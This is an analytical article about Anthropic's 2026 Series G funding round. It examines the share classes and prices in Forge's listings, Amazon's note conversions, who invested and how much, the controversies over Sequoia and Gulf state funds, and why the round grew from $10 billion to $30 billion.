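Forge collects its data on preferred shares from these certificates and related state filings. *Anthropic (ANTH.PVT)*, an unofficial copy of a Yahoo Finance page that carried Forge's data in spring 2026, has two sets of entries for the Series G, dated 26 January and 12 February. These entries are a copy of a copy, so they are only a lead to check against better records. Forge's own listing from October has only the February date, with different amounts.

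| Class | Price per share | 26 January (spring listing) | 12 February (spring listing) | 12 February (October listing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-1 | $259.14 | $15.50 billion | $15.04 billion | $15.16 billion |
| G-2 | $259.14 | $8.00 billion | $7.76 billion | $14.06 billion |
| G-3 | $20.93 | $2.62 billion | $2.54 billion | $0.28 billion |
| G-4 | $233.22 | $0.77 billion | $0.75 billion | $0.50 billion |
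| G-5 | $50.48 | $4.02 billion | $3.90 billion | – |
| Total | | $30.9 billion | $30.0 billion | $30.0 billion |

The January figures are better read as the value of the authorised shares, although the listing labels all these amounts as money raised. G-1 and G-2, the two classes at the full price of $259.1364 a share, total $23.5 billion, or about 91 million shares.

The date, 26 January, fits the press reports because it was the day before the apparent first close, by which time Anthropic would have needed its amended charter in place. The filing doesn't prove that any investor received shares the next day.

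The full-price shares authorised in January came to $23.5 billion. The Financial Times was then reporting an expected total of about $20 billion, so Anthropic had left itself some room, but the amount was $6.5 billion short of the $30 billion it announced on 12 February. Either the company amended its charter again to authorise more full-price shares, or some of the $30 billion came in through the cheaper classes. The second possibility is worth testing because the five January classes total $30.9 billion, close to the announced amount.

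Forge does not explain why the round had two classes of shares at the same price. One may have carried voting rights and the other not. Amazon's preferred shares in Anthropic are non-voting, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a non-voting class of common stock, Class N, held mainly by "strategic business partners". If G-2 was the non-voting class in this round, its $8 billion would fit the estimate of up to about $10 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia, but this is a guess.

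### How far can Forge's amounts be trusted?

In the spring listing, every February figure is about 97% of the January figure for the same class. Real sales would be unlikely to fall short of the authorised number by the same proportion in five classes at four different prices. Forge more likely took the $30.9 billion the charter allowed and scaled every class down until the total matched Anthropic's announcement. If so, the February entries contain no information about which shares investors bought.

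The October listing probably has the same problem. Multiplying its share counts by its prices again gives $30.0 billion for the Series G. It also gives exactly $13 billion for the Series F and $65 billion for the Series H, which followed in May 2026. All three match the totals Anthropic announced. For the Series E, the calculation gives $4.5 billion, but Anthropic announced $3.5 billion, so Forge's data does not always match the company's figure.

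The split between classes changed by October, and a later charter may explain why. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an analysis based on filings and company statements, reports that $5 billion of stock Amazon bought in April was Series G preferred. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the first quarter, describes the stock only as "nonvoting preferred stock".

AllMind's description is plausible. The share price had risen to $589.01 by the Series H, which would have added about $41 billion to the value of the preferred stock Amazon held at the end of March, but Amazon recorded a gain of about $50.5 billion in the second quarter. Another $5 billion of shares bought at the Series G price would account for $6 billion of the difference, although further conversions of Amazon's loans into shares could also have contributed.

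If Anthropic did sell Series G shares in April, it may have enlarged G-2 to make room for them. Forge's October listing would then include later sales in an entry dated 12 February, while still totaling $30 billion. Neither listing can be used to work out how the February round was split between classes.

### Checking the price

Forge's prices are more reliable than its amounts, because scaling the totals would not affect the prices. Amazon's accounts don't give a price per share, but they offer an independent check. At the end of 2025 Amazon valued its Anthropic preferred stock at $14.8 billion. In the first quarter of 2026 it raised that value by about $12.3 billion, or 83%, to reflect "observable changes in price". Forge's price for the main class rose by almost the same percentage, 84%, between the Series F ($140.97) and the Series G ($259.14).

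Nolan (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* that Amazon attributed the markup to the Series G and the conversion of some of its notes, so the comparison uses the right round.

At $259.14 a share, the $350 billion pre-money valuation implies about 1.35 billion existing shares, and $30 billion of full-price sales would add about 116 million. The Series H valuation of $965 billion, at $589.01 a share, implies 1.64 billion shares. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), a guide for retail investors, counts about 18.14 billion fully diluted shares at the public offering, nine months after the Series G. New sales explain only a small part of that increase, so Anthropic must have split each share into about ten. Adjusted for such a split, the Series G price would be roughly $26, which can be compared with the offering price of $83.

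### Where did the cheaper classes come from?

The cheaper share classes almost certainly exist for people who had invested earlier through convertible notes, because no one buying new Anthropic shares in February 2026 could have expected to pay $20.93 when others were paying $259.14. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, often at a price set earlier or at a discount to the next round.

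Converted notes usually need their own class of shares because of the liquidation preference, the amount a preferred shareholder is entitled to receive first in a sale or liquidation. Forge Global lists the preference as one times the purchase price for every Series G class. If a lender converted at $20.93 per share and received ordinary G-1 shares, each share would carry a claim to $259.14, more than twelve times what the lender paid. A separate class keeps the claim at $20.93 per share.

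The prices suggest that these shares came from converted notes. $233.22 is exactly 90% of the Series G price, and $50.48 is 90% of the Series E price of $56.09. Anthropic's Series D also had a class priced at 90% of the full price. A 10% discount is a common reward for investors who put in money before a round's price is set.

Forge also lists an earlier share class at $50.48, dated November 2024. Its only listed investor is Amazon, which is known to have held Anthropic's notes.

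The $20.93 price recurs in the Series E, F, G and H, and it is not a simple discount on any other price in Forge's listing. This would fit one or more old notes with a fixed conversion price, which the holder was converting into shares in stages.

The $233.22 class could have a different origin. According to Financer, Anthropic's final prospectus attributes much of its net losses to changes in the value of convertible notes, derivatives and SAFEs. A SAFE (simple agreement for future equity) converts into shares at a later round, often at a discount, but unlike a convertible note, it is not a loan. A 10% discount would be consistent with either a convertible note or a SAFE.

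The contracts Anthropic filed with its registration statement do not resolve this. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the company had blacked out several conversion prices.

### What did Amazon convert?

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and the end of 2025. It disclosed that some of the notes converted to preferred stock in the first quarter of 2026, the quarter of the Series G. Amazon did not state how many notes it converted or at what price, but its accounts allow an estimate.

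The value of Amazon's preferred stock in Anthropic rose from $14.8 billion to $32.0 billion during the quarter. Of that increase, $12.3 billion was a markup on existing shares and about $4.9 billion was newly converted shares. Amazon also recorded a gain of about $4.5 billion, mainly from the conversion, so the notes it exchanged for the new shares had cost about $0.4 billion.

The figures for the notes Amazon kept support the same conclusion. At the end of December, Amazon valued its notes at $45.8 billion, including $39.5 billion of unrealised gain, so they had cost $6.3 billion. The notes it still held at the end of March had cost $5.9 billion.

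Notes that cost $0.4 billion thus became shares worth $4.9 billion, a ratio of about twelve to one. Converting at $20.93 a share into shares worth $259.14 would give 12.4 to one. The published figures are rounded, so the true ratio could be from about ten to sixteen. Even the low end of that range rules out $50.48 as the price for most of the conversion, because that price would give about five to one.

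The estimate shows another weakness in Forge's October listing. At $259.14 each, $4.9 billion worth of shares is about 19 million shares, but Forge lists only 13.3 million in the whole $20.93 class.

Google's stake does not allow a similar test. Nolan describes the stake, roughly 14%, as straight equity and contrasts it with Amazon's mix of stock and notes.

### Do conversions count in the $30 billion?

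The announced size of a round can include both converted notes and new cash. If Anthropic had counted all three cheaper classes at the amounts in the spring listing, $7.2 billion of the $30 billion would have been invested earlier, and the remaining $22.8 billion would have bought shares at the full price.

Amazon's accounts make this very unlikely. The January charter authorized enough shares to convert $6.6 billion of notes at $20.93 and $50.48 a share, close to the $6.3 billion Amazon had paid for its outstanding notes. Anthropic was probably making sure Amazon could convert all of them if it chose to. Amazon converted only about $0.4 billion, so other holders would have had to convert $6.8 billion of notes for conversions to reach $7.2 billion.

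Forge's October listing, though flawed, also suggests that much of the allowance went unused. It lists no Series G class at $50.48 but has a Series H class at that price, so Anthropic may have carried the unused allowance over to the next round.

The large losses Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026 support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz attributed the loss of about $80 billion to notes that the company had to revalue as its share price rose. Those notes must still have been outstanding well after February for the later price rise to affect them so much.

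The valuation is also easier to explain if nearly all of the $30 billion bought full-price shares. Each dollar of notes converted at $20.93 a share produces shares worth more than $12 at the full price of $259.14.

If the $30 billion included $7.2 billion of notes, the post-money valuation would depend on whether the pre-money share count already included the shares those notes would become. It would be about $425 billion if the count left them out, and about $373 billion if it included them, because only the $22.8 billion of new purchases would then be added. Neither figure matches Anthropic's $380 billion. Forge's valuation for 26 January, $373.83 billion, is close to $350 billion plus the $23.5 billion of full-price shares then authorised, which suggests Forge, too, left the cheaper classes out of the increase.

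Anthropic's rounded numbers could still include a small conversion of notes into shares. Amazon's $0.4 billion and the full $0.77 billion authorised for the $233.22 class would together be about 4% of the round. The percentage would be higher if Anthropic had counted Amazon's new shares at their February value of $4.9 billion instead of what Amazon paid for the notes. That would be an odd way to describe money raised, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't rule it out.

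The more likely reading of the filings is that Anthropic sold close to $30 billion of shares at the full price, including those bought by Microsoft and Nvidia. If so, it would have needed to authorise about $6 billion more in shares after 26 January, which suggests that the round was still growing after its first close.

### What the prospectus can settle

The best evidence would be the footnotes to the financial statements in Anthropic's registration statement and final prospectus. They normally list each class of preferred stock, with the shares authorised and issued and the amount received. They should also show which convertible notes became shares and when. The estimates above are based on Forge's data and Amazon's accounts and have not been checked against those footnotes.

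Even an exact count of Series G shares from the prospectus might include some sold after the February round. Financer dates its half-year figures to 30 June 2026. If Amazon did buy $5 billion of Series G shares in April, the total on that date would include about 19 million shares that were not part of the $30 billion Anthropic announced in February.

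## Who supplied the larger sum?

Press reports give amounts for only five financial investors, who together account for about a sixth of the $30 billion. These figures all come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters before Anthropic announced the round on 12 February. Anthropic's announcement included a long list of participants but no amounts, and GIC (2026) gave none in its statement about leading the round.

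### The reported cheques

| Investor | Reported sum | Date of report | Place on Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIC | $1.5 billion | 18 January | Lead |
| Coatue | $1.5 billion | 18 January | Lead |
| ICONIQ | More than $1 billion | 6 February | Co-lead |
| MGX | Hundreds of millions, still under discussion | 10 February | Co-lead |
| Altimeter | More than $200 million | 11 February | Other significant investor |

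The figure for Altimeter Capital, an American technology investor, comes from Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026), published the day before the announcement.

If ICONIQ and Altimeter invested only their minimums, and MGX invested between $200 million and $900 million, the five supplied $4.4 billion to $5.1 billion. That leaves about $25 billion. Microsoft and Nvidia probably invested around $10 billion of that under their November 2025 pledges. The other $15 billion would then have come mostly from the 32 remaining financial investors on Anthropic's list, an average of about $470 million each. The average could be as low as $310 million if Microsoft and Nvidia invested the full $15 billion they pledged, or close to $780 million if they invested very little.

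Even the lowest of these averages is well above the $200 million minimum reported for Altimeter, so some of the investors without a reported sum probably invested very large amounts. The obvious candidates are the other three co-leads, D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer and Founders Fund. But co-lead status is a poor guide to the size of an investment, since MGX was also a co-lead and invested less than $1 billion, if Bloomberg's sources two days earlier were right.

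GIC and Coatue, the two leads that negotiated the price, may also have invested more as the round grew, but other investors supplied most of the increase. The leads' combined $3 billion was 30% of the original $10 billion target but only 10% of the final total. Keeping a 30% share would have required $9 billion, and there are no reports of them investing close to that much.

The prospectus for Anthropic's public offering is unlikely to disclose many of the missing sums. A company going public normally has to name only those shareholders who are directors or executives, are selling in the offering, or own more than 5%. At the February valuation, $1.5 billion bought about 0.4% of Anthropic.

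### Expected and final investors

On 27 January, the Financial Times published the fullest list of expected investors. According to Bloomberg Law's summary, GIC and Coatue were leading, Sequoia Capital was making a big investment, and five existing backers were likely to take part: ICONIQ, Lightspeed Venture Partners, Menlo Ventures, G Squared and Factorial Funds. All of these firms except G Squared and Factorial Funds appear in the announcement.

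Anthropic named 37 financial investors: two leads, five co-leads and 30 others. The Financial Times had therefore identified fewer than one in six. It had named only ICONIQ among the five eventual co-leads and had missed Founders Fund, which Bloomberg identifies as Peter Thiel's firm. Its sources knew the core of the round well but not the part that made it so large.

Anthropic (2025) named 22 investors in the Series F, and 17 of them returned five months later for the Series G. The five not named again were General Atlantic, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, WCM Investment Management and two T. Rowe Price companies. The Series G list had 20 names that were not on the Series F list, including Sequoia, Temasek, MGX, Bessemer Venture Partners, Morgan Stanley Investment Management and the hedge fund Appaloosa. Not all 20 were new shareholders, since the Financial Times had called one of them,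 Menlo Ventures, an existing backer.

None of these lists is complete. Anthropic wrote that "significant investors in this round include" the 30 firms, which leaves room for smaller participants. G Squared and Factorial Funds may have dropped out or received no allotment, or they may have bought too few shares to be named. The same is true of the five firms missing since the Series F. There were at least 37 investors, and unnamed ones may have supplied part of the unexplained $15 billion.

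### Sequoia and the custom against backing rivals

The Silicon Valley venture firm Sequoia had never invested in Anthropic before. According to The Decoder's *New Sequoia leadership greenlights first Anthropic investment amid $25 billion raise*, its former chief, Roelof Botha, had avoided Anthropic and warned against concentrating venture capital in a few highly valued start-ups. Sequoia ousted him in November 2025, and Pat Grady and Alfred Lin took over. About two months later, the firm was preparing a major investment in Anthropic.

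The decision drew attention because Sequoia already owned shares in two of Anthropic's competitors, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. It had first backed OpenAI in 2021 and joined several of its later rounds. Venture firms have traditionally picked one company in a market and stayed out of its rivals, as Sequoia itself once did. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI backer Sequoia Capital in talks to join Anthropic's proposed $25B megaround* (2026) reported that in 2020 the firm walked away from the payments company Finix after deciding that it competed too closely with Stripe, an older Sequoia investment. Sequoia gave up its Finix shares and the $21 million it had paid for them.

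The custom exists partly because investors learn secrets. A venture firm that owns a large part of a young company often has a seat on its board, sees its plans and advises its managers, and it can hardly do this loyally for two competitors at once. OpenAI included a protection against this in its 2024 funding round. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the terms under oath in 2025 while defending himself against a lawsuit brought by Musk. According to SiliconANGLE, he said that OpenAI did not forbid its investors to back rivals, but could end their access to its confidential information if they did. He called this "industry standard". Techzine specified that the restriction applied to investors who actively invest in competitors. Both accounts predate Sequoia's purchase, so they do not show whether OpenAI used this right against Sequoia.

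Sequoia's relationship with Altman was also at stake. Sequoia had backed his first start-up, Loopt, and he later scouted for the firm and helped introduce it to Stripe.

People close to Sequoia offered two justifications to the Financial Times. One was that OpenAI and Anthropic would eventually serve different parts of the AI market, so there was no need to pick a single winner. This is hard to reconcile with how the companies were behaving. Bloomberg's report on the finished round described Anthropic as gaining ground on its "rival OpenAI", and OpenAI would have little reason to keep its secrets from Anthropic's shareholders if it did not fear competition from Anthropic.

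The other justification was that the round had grown too large to count as ordinary venture investing and was closer to buying shares in an established company. Even a $1.5 billion cheque bought less than half of 1% of Anthropic, and people who own such small stakes in listed companies hold competitors' shares all the time. The rest of the investor list also fits this description, since it includes hedge funds, asset managers and JPMorganChase. Bloomberg Law added that OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to close record rounds and had to draw on many of the same investors. Altimeter was also backing both companies, although it had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever.

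Small stakes reduce the worry about loyalty more than they reduce Botha's. A firm that owns parts of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic is protected against choosing the wrong laboratory, but it loses on all three if customers want less AI than the industry is building for. If OpenAI does stop sharing information with the firm, the firm will have to judge one of its largest holdings knowing less than before.

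Sequoia and Altimeter don't seem to have regretted the choice. Anthropic (2026) named both among the four leads of its $65 billion Series H in May, when the share price was about 2.3 times what they had paid in February. Their profit doesn't settle the argument about conflicts of interest, because a firm can make money on two rivals and still have served one of them badly.

### State funds

Governments own or control four of the 37 named investors. Singapore owns GIC and Temasek, Qatar owns the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), and Abu Dhabi controls MGX, an investment company that specialises in AI. Temasek and QIA are among the 30 investors listed below the leads and co-leads.

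The reported sums for GIC and MGX total $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion, or 6% to 8% of the round. No figure has emerged for QIA or Temasek. QIA could have afforded a large investment, since Darasha, writing for the news site Zawya, put its assets at more than $580 billion.

State funds suit a company that expects to raise money repeatedly, because they can keep buying as the sums grow. GIC calls this its "lifecycle investment approach". It invested in the Series F, led the Series G and co-led the Series H, and QIA took part in all three. MGX and Temasek were not on the list of Series F investors, so they may have first invested in February.

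Their shares gave these governments very little formal power. MGX's reported investment would have bought less than 0.25% of the company. Under the structure in Anthropic's registration statement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, but it came only with the public offering and so offered no protection in February.

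### Anthropic's decision to take Gulf money

In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, the home countries of MGX and QIA. In the Slack message, obtained by Wired, he accepted that this would enrich "dictators" and wrote, "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it."

His main reason was money. He wrote that Anthropic would gain "a very large benefit" from access to Gulf capital, and that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle on which to run a business. He also conceded that the investment would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over the company. The voting stakes are small, but a fund that might put billions into the next round has some influence over a company that needs the money.

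In the same message, Amodei said he expected accusations of hypocrisy and dismissed them as a "Comms Headache" created by commentators who understood the issues poorly. The accusations came quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the message with his earlier argument that democracies should decide how powerful AI enters the world. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the plan an ethical reversal but conceded that the dilemma might be unavoidable for AI companies. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the plan with Anthropic's long effort to present itself as the company that puts safety first.

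The criticism resumed after Anthropic received the money. In May 2026 the company published a policy paper arguing that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". The Intercept replied in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) that Abu Dhabi, an absolute monarchy without political parties or a free press, owned part of Anthropic through MGX. It also pointed to MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who runs the Emirates' national security and intelligence services. Researchers and news reports have linked him to the surveillance of dissidents. Anthropic declined to comment, and MGX did not respond.

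Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the investment made Anthropic's case against authoritarianism look "more based on a cynical policy position than a sincere passion for democracy". He generally agreed with the company's proposals, including limits on selling advanced chips to China, but objected to the motives he saw behind them. The investment is weak evidence of those motives, since The Intercept itself thought the stake was probably small and gave limited influence. Someone could sincerely want democracies to lead in AI and still decide that Gulf money would help an American company stay ahead. But the investment is still inconsistent with Anthropic's public argument, which is about authoritarian governments in general, because Amodei had acknowledged in private that it would benefit some of them.

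It is less clear how much Anthropic needed the two funds' money. MGX reportedly contributed at most 3% of the Series G, so the round would have far exceeded its original target without MGX. But QIA's contribution is unknown and may have mattered more. Anthropic may also have needed the funds more later, since both joined the much larger Series H.

Abu Dhabi's benefit is easier to estimate. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) reported an offering price of $83 a share, a little over three times the Series G price after adjusting for the apparent share split. If MGX invested between $200 million and $900 million in February and kept its shares, its stake was worth roughly $0.6 billion to $2.9 billion at the offering price.

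## Why did the round grow?

Investors offered Anthropic far more than the $10 billion it first sought, and Anthropic accepted much of the excess. Unnamed people told reporters about the investors' interest while the round was still open. Anthropic's reasons for accepting the extra money are harder to establish, because its announcement listed uses for the money but didn't explain why the company wanted $30 billion instead of $10 billion.

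About half of the $20 billion increase probably came from counting Microsoft's and Nvidia's earlier pledges, so the main question is why other investors put in about $20 billion when Anthropic had asked for $10 billion.

### How much did investors want to buy?

Bloomberg, citing sources, reported on 6 February that Anthropic would raise more than double its original target "thanks in part to excess investor interest", which left room for other causes. Reuters omitted "in part" when it summarised Bloomberg's report, and attributed the increase to excess interest. Fernholz (2026) also omitted it in *Anthropic closes in on $20B round*, writing in TechCrunch that investor demand had led the company to raise twice its original target.

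Only one figure for the excess demand has emerged. According to eWEEK, an investor in the round told the Financial Times that demand was five or six times the original goal, which would be $50 billion to $60 billion. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person, who had an interest in making the shares sound scarce, and because investors who expect a company to cut their allotments often ask for more than they want. It is also unclear whether the figure included demand from Microsoft and Nvidia.

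A lower figure has better support. Stock News' *AI Unicorn Anthropic's Latest Funding Frenzy*, a 22 January account that closely matches Bloomberg's, cited several people as saying that backers had already committed more than the $10 billion Anthropic wanted from investment firms. A commitment is harder for an investor to withdraw than an expression of interest.

If the investor who spoke to the Financial Times was even roughly right, Anthropic turned away more money than it accepted. Financial investors seem to have supplied about $20 billion, or 33% to 40% of the demand the investor described. That much demand would have allowed a much larger round, so it can explain how the round was able to grow but not why it stopped at $30 billion.

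Investor interest continued into February. In the week of the announcement, Reuters reported that the asset manager Blackstone was increasing its stake in Anthropic to about $1 billion, according to DealStreetAsia. Blackstone's funds had already bought shares in the Series F, so only part of the $1 billion was new money.

Some of this appetite was for AI companies in general. Semafor's *Investors upped their AI bets, despite fears of bubble* (2026) grouped the Anthropic round with SoftBank's talks to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI and rising orders at ASML, which makes equipment for chip factories. But Axios reported that Wall Street favoured Google and Anthropic, which it believed were selling well to businesses, over OpenAI and xAI, which it saw as depending more on consumers.

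Stock News reported that some potential investors were unhappy with Anthropic's partnerships with its own suppliers. It did not say whether any of them decided not to invest for that reason.

### Which news came early enough?

Most of the impressive business figures Anthropic published on 12 February came too late to explain the larger round, because investors decided based on what they knew by late January. Investors had committed more than $10 billion by about 21 January, and the Financial Times reported the doubled target on 27 January.

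| News | When it became public | Early enough to explain the doubling? |
|---|---|---|
| Run-rate revenue above $9 billion at the end of 2025 | By about 21 January | Yes |
| Claude Code's run-rate revenue more than doubling from 1 January | 12 February | In part, if investors saw the growth as it happened |
| Higher revenue forecasts | 27 January | Only if investors saw them privately |
| Fall in software shares after the Cowork plugins | Week ending 6 February | No |
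| Opus 4.6 | Week before the announcement | No |
| Run-rate revenue of $14 billion | 12 February | No, though some of the growth came earlier |

The best explanation is Anthropic's end-of-year revenue figure. The company's run rate had more than doubled in about six months, from $4 billion in July 2025, and Stock News directly linked investors' enthusiasm to this growth. But the figure can't have been much of a surprise, because Reuters had predicted it in October and Anthropic knew its own revenue when it set out to raise only $10 billion. Strong revenue therefore explains why investors wanted shares better than it explains why they wanted so many more than Anthropic had expected.

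Revenue growth in January may explain some of that gap. Anthropic reported a run rate of $14 billion on 12 February, about $5 billion more than six weeks earlier. If growth was steady, the run rate was around $11 billion by 21 January. Companies usually show current figures to investors considering large purchases, so those in the talks may have seen revenue rise above the figures the lead investors had negotiated on. Since the price didn't change, the shares were becoming cheaper relative to revenue.

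Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, supplied a good deal of this growth. Its run-rate revenue more than doubled between the start of the year and 12 February, to over $2.5 billion. That increase of at least $1.25 billion was about a quarter of the company's total increase. According to one analysis that Anthropic cited, Claude Code accounted for 4% of public code changes on the hosting site GitHub, twice its share a month earlier. Axios reported that one in five businesses using Ramp, a provider of corporate cards and expense software, now paid for Anthropic's products, up from one in 25 a year before.

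About 79% of the OpenAI customers in Ramp's data also paid Anthropic, so Anthropic's gains had not come from businesses leaving its main rival. This overlap was also a reason for caution about betting on a single winner.

The role of the forecasts is less clear. On 27 January The Information reported that Anthropic expected sales of as much as $18 billion in 2026 and $55 billion in 2027. The earlier projections were $15.2 billion and $38.9 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. Headlines focused on the roughly 20% increase for 2026, but the 2027 forecast had risen by 41%, and investors buying at a $350 billion valuation were paying mostly for later years.

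The public learned of these forecasts on the same day as the doubled target, too late to influence commitments already made. Investors in the round may well have seen them earlier. The Information did not date the projections, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges* describes quarterly projections that Anthropic shared with investors that spring, during its next round. The new forecasts could plausibly have increased demand in January, but no report connects the two.

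The February selloff in software and financial services shares cannot have caused the round's target to double, because the Financial Times had already reported the $20 billion target before shares fell. Bloomberg reported on 6 February that a new Anthropic model for office work had set off the multibillion-dollar selloff. Reuters instead blamed the plugins that adapt Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to fields such as law, sales and finance.

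These events could have attracted late buyers. Investors who owned software shares had just seen how much Anthropic might reduce the value of those shares, and owning part of Anthropic would offset some of that loss. But if financial investors were already expected in late January to supply about $20 billion, and ended up supplying about that much, then February's news explains little of the round's growth.

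### Why did Anthropic sell more shares?

When investors want more shares than a company planned to sell, it can cut each investor's allotment, ask for a higher price, or direct buyers to its employees' shares instead of selling more of its own. Anthropic directed some buyers to employees' shares through a tender offer in February. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, puts that offer at $5 billion to $6 billion. But Anthropic raised several times as much for itself.

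Anthropic gave broad reasons for the fundraising. It said the investment would pay for research, product development and infrastructure, which a $10 billion round would also have funded. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the fundraising reflected "incredible demand" from customers.

Fernholz wrote more directly that competition between the leading laboratories and the cost of computing had made Anthropic "eager to raise as quickly as possible". He did not attribute this to anyone, so it is best read as a reporter's judgement. Evidence from inside the company supports only the cost of computing as a motive.

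**The cost of computing.** The Information reported on 27 January that Anthropic's expenses were growing faster than its revenue. The company now expected to start bringing in more cash than it spent in 2028, a year later than it had previously projected. The extra year of using up cash gave it an obvious reason to raise more. This is the best evidence from the time of the round about why Anthropic would want to sell more shares, because it comes from the company's own projections.

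Anthropic did not need a $30 billion round to pay its day-to-day bills. Sacra's figures show that its operations used only $2 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025, and it raised $13 billion that September. Its operating loss for 2025 was larger, at more than $8 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*), and $10 billion would have covered little more than one similar year. But an operating loss can include costs that a company doesn't pay in cash, such as shares given to employees.

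Anthropic's contracts were a bigger concern. Its $30 billion Azure agreement and $50 billion plan for American data centres together came to eight times the round's original $10 billion target.

But Anthropic had made both promises before it asked for $10 billion, so although they explain why it could use more money, they don't explain why it changed its mind during January. The revised cost forecast is the only known supply-side change from about that time, and it too may have been ready before the talks began.

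Anthropic may have chosen $10 billion as an amount it was sure to get, intending from the start to accept more if investors offered it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Banks on Increased AI Demand for 28% Growth Jump* cites a source of The Information as saying that the company originally planned to raise roughly $3.5 billion in its Series F. It raised $13 billion, 3.7 times as much. A modest target is easy to fill, and filling it quickly encourages other investors to join, whereas a company that asks for $30 billion and gets $20 billion looks weak. This would explain the timing better than any piece of news, but the evidence is a pattern across two rounds.

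**Rivals' fundraising.** xAI raised $20 billion in early January. Later that month Reuters reported that SoftBank and OpenAI were in funding talks that could value OpenAI at about $830 billion, and by 6 February Bloomberg was reporting that OpenAI might raise as much as $100 billion. A $10 billion round would have looked small in comparison. A laboratory with more money can reserve more chips and data centres, leaving fewer for its competitors.

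OpenAI was courting many of the same investors, and some funds limit how much they put into one industry, so Anthropic had reason to take their money before they committed it elsewhere. This would explain the hurry Fernholz described. The evidence for it is the timing, since none of the reports quotes anyone at Anthropic linking the size of the round to its rivals' plans.

Anthropic was already preparing to go public. The Information reported that bankers expected an offering as soon as late 2026 and suggested that the extra spending could worry investors before then. A large cash balance would ease that worry and let the company delay the offering if markets fell.

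The prospect of a listing also gave Anthropic a reason to sell fewer shares in February, if it expected the public to pay more for them within a year. That prospect therefore explains investors' demand for shares better than Anthropic's willingness to sell them, because a listing would give private investors a way to sell. Anthropic also had other chances to raise private money before going public, and in May it announced its $65 billion Series H (Anthropic, 2026).

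### Did Anthropic need the money?

Anthropic's later accounts show that investors had good reason to want the shares. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reported revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. That was 90% of Anthropic's highest January forecast for the whole year. First-quarter revenue alone was $4.7 billion, more than the total for 2025.

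Nobody in the round could have known this. Even Anthropic had not predicted it, and its forecasts were probably the most optimistic that investors saw. The results show that the buyers were right, but not what persuaded them.

The accounts give less support to the idea that Anthropic needed the money to pay its bills. Mowshowitz found that it still had about $131 billion, nearly all the money it had ever raised. Its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, so they did not use up any of the Series G.

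The $131 billion includes $65 billion from the Series H, which Anthropic announced a month before the accounts closed on 30 June. Without the Series H, Anthropic would have had about $66 billion. If the Series G had also stopped at $10 billion, it would have had about $46 billion, assuming it spent the same amount and raised nothing else in their place. By this rough calculation, Anthropic could have paid what it owed in the first half of the year without the extra $20 billion.

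Anthropic needed the money when it made its decision, since in January it expected to keep using up cash until 2028. The cash stayed unspent largely because revenue grew and the business did much better than the forecast Anthropic had used to raise it. That spring Anthropic told investors to expect an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter, and it made $974 million, its first operating profit.

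A company can have already committed cash it hasn't spent. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Sacra breaks this total down by date.

| | Amount | Share covered by cash and short-term investments |
|---|---|---|
| Due in the year after 30 September 2026 | $69.8 billion | All |
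| Due before 2031 | $447.5 billion | 29% |
| All commitments, to 2045 | $895.4 billion | 15% |

Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, almost the same as in June. Without money from customers, that would cover less than two years of spending at the first year's rate. The balance looks very large compared with the company's past spending, but rather small compared with what it has promised to spend.

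Anthropic is supposed to pay most of its bills with revenue from customers, but it is uncertain whether that revenue will be enough. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) concluded that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for Anthropic to recoup its spending. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, that growth had slowed to 47% from 144% the quarter before, and that the company had returned to an operating loss. If growth slows further, Anthropic will still have to pay its bills, and cash raised in advance gives it time to renegotiate or find other funds.

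The third quarter also showed the cost of reserving too little computing capacity. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It had plenty of cash by then but too little reserved capacity. But suppliers have to believe that a customer can pay before they build data centres for it, and $30 billion in new capital makes that easier to believe than $10 billion would. This is probably the best supply-side case for the larger round, although it is an inference from how such contracts work.

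Anthropic signed most of the $895.4 billion in contracts after January, so that total cannot have been a reason for decisions made that month. Almazora's headline put the computing bill at $518 billion in late September, and Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion a month later. The three totals may not cover the same contracts, but each is many times the $80 billion in plans known at the start of the year. The money Anthropic raised may also have allowed it to commit to more spending.

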